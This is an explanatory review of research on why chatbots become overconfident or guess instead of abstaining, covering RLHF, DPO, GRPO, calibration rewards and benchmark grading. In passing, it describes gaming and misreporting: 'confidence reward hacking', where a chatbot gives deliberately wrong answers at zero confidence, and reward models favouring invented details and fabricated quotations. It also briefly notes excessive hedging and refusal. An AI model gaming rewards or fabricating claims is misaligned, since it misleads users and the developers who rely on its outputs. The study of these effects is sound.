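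Training with prompts that asked for confidence scores gives much stronger support. With the uncorrected reward model, Llama3-8B had a higher ECE than the SFT model in 9 of 12 tests, though Mistral-7B did so in only 6. In three of the Llama3-8B tests, ECE and accuracy added up to exactly 100% and AUC was 0.5, as happens when a chatbot gives every answer full confidence. PPO-M used the same prompts with the repaired reward model, and its ECE was lower in all 24 tests across the two models. Since the main difference between these runs was the reward model, this is good evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can make a chatbot overconfident. However, the bias had little direct effect when the training prompts never asked for a score.

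Overconfidence was also present before RLHF. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) Llama3-8B model got only 12% of direct answers right but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.861, which implies an average confidence of about 98%.

The PPO repairs mostly lowered confidence and did not reliably make it more informative. PPO-M had a lower ECE than the SFT model in all 24 tests but a higher AUC in only 13. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PPO-M cut Mistral-7B's ECE on direct answers from 0.095 to 0.011, which is almost perfect, but AUC fell from 0.588 to 0.509, close to chance. The chatbot's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

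A version of PPO-M for DPO did better. Leng and colleagues added the two confidence terms to the usual DPO objective and trained a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. The resulting model's AUC was higher than the SFT model's in all 12 tests, reaching 0.76 on SciQ with written reasoning. Better discrimination is therefore possible, but newer systems still have the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that fewer than 5% of three models' answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Rewarding good calibration lowered ECE, but confidence stayed concentrated on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as correct ones.

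### Where else overconfidence comes from

Other experiments compare base models, which have had only their initial training, with finished chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU. The later training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but also raised ECE by 0.13, measured from the probabilities the models assigned to each option. The finished chatbots' stated confidence was also less well calibrated. Part of the effect depended on whose answer it appeared to be. When the researchers presented an answer as the chatbot's own, its stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher than when they presented the same answer as the user's. Reward models' tendency to score confident answers higher doesn't obviously explain that gap.

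In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger change in token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the pieces of text it produces. They counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of models and about 22,000 factual questions, the finished chatbots made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as the base models. The researchers also followed one Llama model through its training stages. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference training with DPO then widened the gap between the most probable answer and the alternatives. At least for token probabilities, preference training seems to intensify a change that begins during supervised fine-tuning.

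Preference training can harm calibration even when the preferences don't favor confident wording. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or an empty reply. Supervised fine-tuning produced well-calibrated confidence, while GRPO and DPO made calibration worse. The amplification described earlier may partly explain the DPO result, since that run used a $\beta$ of only 0.05.

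Researchers have also begun to trace how chatbots arrive at the confidence they state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) corrupted a model's representation of its answer, then restored the activations at selected positions. Restoring them just after the answer recovered part of the original confidence, and restoring them where the model was about to state its confidence recovered nearly all of it. This suggests that the model partly determines its confidence when it finishes the answer and retrieves it later.

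Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the model components that inflate confidence in wrong answers. They had two small chatbots answer factual questions and rate their own confidence, then swapped the wrong answers for correct ones and measured how the preference for high ratings changed. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for much of the inflation. Cutting less than 0.6% of the connections between components removed 74% to 79% of the preference. Shifting the activations of ten components reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset from 0.49 to 0.11 in one chatbot and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

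These components responded to the answer the chatbot had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the components add a default level of high confidence. That would explain how a chatbot can hold information about its own errors but still rate nearly every answer highly. Both chatbots had been through the later stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether RLHF created the default or strengthened an existing one. The researchers propose looking for the same components in base, SFT and RLHF versions of one model.

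## Whether the result is more false statements, and whether raters are to blame

Overconfidence would most likely add false statements by leading a chatbot to guess where it would otherwise have abstained. An illustration shows when a rater's scores would encourage this. Suppose a guess is right with probability $p$, and the rater notices a wrong answer with probability $d$. The rater gives +1 to an answer that seems right, −1 to one that they can see is wrong, and 0 to an abstention. The guess earns +1 unless it is wrong and the rater notices, so its average score is

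$$1 - 2d(1-p).$$

If a guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing beats abstaining unless the rater catches more than about 71% of errors. Even with a random guess at a birthday, which is almost never right, the rater has to catch just over half of the errors for abstaining to be the better choice. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught far fewer than that in assertive texts.

The rater in this example does not prefer confident answers, and guessing scores better than abstaining only because the rater misses some errors. A harsher penalty can make up for the missed errors. If an error that the rater notices loses $\lambda$ points instead of 1, the average score for guessing is $1 - (1+\lambda)\,d\,(1-p)$. When $p$ and $d$ are both 0.3, abstaining scores better if $\lambda$ is above about 3.8.

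### False statements before and after preference training

The early results for InstructGPT, from 2022, seem to contradict step 4. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although its smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

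But GPT-3 had not been through supervised fine-tuning either, so these figures don't show whether RLHF or the earlier stage caused the improvement. Summaries are also a favorable case, because raters can catch errors more easily with the source text at hand.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, compared a model before and after preference training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, then trained it with DPO to give more helpful answers. They counted errors with an automatic tool that splits each answer into claims and checks each one. The table shows the results for biographies of 183 people.

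| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples in the prompt) | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT, then DPO for helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| SFT, then DPO for accuracy | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| FLAME, which adds accuracy to both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chatbot | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

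DPO for helpfulness added about eight false claims and between three and four true ones to each biography. The number of false claims also rose on two other sets of factual questions, from 29.0 to 34.6 and from 25.8 to 26.8. However, the share of claims that were true rose by 3 points on the first set and fell by 1.5 points on the second. Answers became 22% to 69% longer across the three sets, so most of the extra false claims came from the added length, and individual claims were about as reliable as before.

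The effect was worst on subjects the model had learned little about. When asked about the little-known Marianne McAndrew, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT and FLAME models wrote shorter ones. All three gave detailed and mostly correct accounts of the better-known Ji Sung.

The fourth row of the table is the best evidence that the content of the preferences matters. It has the same SFT model and training method as the third row, but the preferred answers were the more accurate ones, and false claims fell instead of rising. Rewarding helpful, detailed answers can therefore produce more false statements. It is less clear whether human raters would have the same effect, because the SFT model itself judged which answers were more helpful. The researchers also didn't measure hedging or stated confidence, so the result supports the argument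 about detail but provides little evidence about confidence. Meta used human comparisons to train Llama 2 Chat, which made the most false claims of all, but its example answers were different too.

Supervised fine-tuning had already nearly doubled the number of false claims, a larger increase than DPO caused. Lin and colleagues attribute this to example answers containing facts new to the model, which train it to state things it hasn't learned. They tested this idea on the smaller Llama 2 7B, whose biographies were 55.4% true when it had access to retrieved documents and 39.1% true when it didn't. They then ran DPO with the document-based biographies as the preferred answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers. Without documents to consult, the resulting model made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 23.7 before DPO.

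Training on preferences that favored the more accurate source made the model less accurate. A rater with perfect judgment could cause the same problem by choosing answers containing facts the chatbot could not know. This is less likely in ordinary RLHF, where raters mostly compare the chatbot's own answers. When Lin and colleagues built the pairs from the small model's own biographies and preferred the more accurate ones, the model became more accurate.

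### A length penalty that raised confidence

If a preference for detail adds false claims, developers might train for shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. They trained it with GRPO against a reward model from the Skywork family, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run.

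| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| ECE on TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC on TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

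Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. This counts against the simple claim that RLHF causes overconfidence, especially since Fein and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model strongly penalizes hedges. But Meta had already post-trained the chatbot, and its stated confidence was 25 points above its accuracy before this training began. The training was also short and used only one reward model and one set of prompts.

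With the strongest penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and higher confidence for 4. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty led the chatbot to drop its hedges, which take up words and which reward models score lower anyway, but they did not test this directly. Dropping hedges also wouldn't explain why a chatbot that could answer a question correctly would stop doing so.

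The accuracy figures are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%. The researchers think abstentions probably didn't increase, but they did not count them, so some of the lost correct answers may have been replaced by "I don't know" rather than by false statements. They also cite an earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues in which a similar length penalty seemed to make chatbots refuse too often.

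Lamparth and colleagues also describe an audit by Wang and colleagues, who rewrote answers without changing their length and scored them with the same Skywork reward model. The model gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details or a fabricated quotation from a named official. Training a chatbot on such scores could lead it to make more false statements without any change in its confidence.

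### Guessing without raters

Kalai and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't need raters at all. Its first part concerns pretraining, a model's initial training on text. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model as the judge: it accepts a statement if it assigns that statement a high enough probability. If the model misjudges a share $e$ of the statements, then the share of errors in the text it generates is at least

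$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false answers to a question, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements will therefore give false answers more than 19% of the time.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The share of facts that occur only once in the training data can be used to estimate how many the model has missed. If 20% of birthday facts occur only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This holds even if the training data contains no errors, but only for models that are well calibrated, as base models often are. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination completely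 by answering from a fixed database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

The second part explains why later training doesn't teach chatbots to do this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. In the illustration's terms, a grader with an answer key catches every error, so $d$ is 1, but errors carry no penalty, so $\lambda$ is 0. A guess then scores $p$ on average and never scores lower than an abstention. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

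This argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but those scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to compare and select models. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers has a more direct effect, because it uses the same right-or-wrong grade as the training reward.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied that reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. A correct solution earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong solution lost $\lambda$ points. The prompt always allowed the model to abstain. When $\lambda$ was 0, the model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. When $\lambda$ was 1, 2 or 5, it answered fewer than 2% wrongly.

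The model also learned to abstain more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%). With a penalty of 10, it briefly abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles before returning to about 10%, so it had not lost the ability to solve them. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model's wrong answers fell from 11.4% with no penalty to 6.25% with a penalty of 1, while its correct answers fell by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems.

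No rater took part in this training, so human preferences are not necessary for a chatbot to learn to guess. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in finished chatbots comes from right-or-wrong rewards, because Qwen3-1.7B was already a chatbot when the training began.

Telling chatbots about a penalty for wrong answers is much less effective than training them with one. Mohamadi and colleagues warned 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

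### Rewards for admitting doubt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each benchmark question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. Answering then raises the chatbot's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%.

RLCR, a training method from Damani and colleagues, rewards a chatbot for stating its confidence accurately rather than for abstaining. The chatbot gives a confidence $s$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $s$ and that number (the Brier score). An answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. At 30% confidence, the rewards are 0.51 and −0.09.

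Under RLCR, a chatbot with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.27 by stating 90% confidence and +0.09 by stating 30%. Its average reward is always highest when it states its actual chance of being right, whereas the PPO-C reward of Leng and colleagues is highest at 0% or 100%. But +0.09 is still more than zero, so RLCR doesn't stop the chatbot from guessing. It does make the chatbot state how confident it is in the guess, so a developer or user can discard answers below some level of confidence. When Mohamadi and colleagues compared their method with a model trained in this style, the two did equally well when errors weren't penalized, but their method did better when they were.

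Such a reward can encourage wrong answers if its two parts are badly balanced. If the Brier score counted double, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would average −0.12. The chatbot would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and gives methods for constructing rewards that prevent it.

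Long answers need a different reward because they contain many claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines one called FactGRPO, which divides the number of supported claims by one plus the total number of claims. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 scores 0.67, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.78. The reward favors the longer answer even though it has ten unsupported claims instead of one. A reward's formula can therefore favor detail without any rater being involved.

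Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show how much abstention can affect the number of wrong answers from finished chatbots. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on only 1%. By attempting almost every question, it gained 2 points of accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison to show that accuracy scores hide this difference in errors, but it doesn't show which change in training made the newer model abstain more often.

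### Where the explanations compete

Right-or-wrong grading explains why chatbots guess but not why they would drop their hedges, because a program that checks only the final answer gives "3 July" the same grade with or without "I'm not sure, but" in front of it. A reward model that penalizes hedges would explain their absence. Raters' preference for detail could also explain why chatbots add doubtful claims to open-ended answers, which usually have no answer key.

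If raters were the main cause of guessing on questions with one short answer, chatbots should abstain more on those questions when developers replace raters with automatic checks. The logic puzzle results suggest otherwise, since abstention appeared only when errors were penalized. Human raters and right-or-wrong rewards can still both encourage guessing in the same chatbot. A developer might, for example, use right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics and human comparisons for advice.

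Raters' influence also depends on what developers ask them to reward. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.
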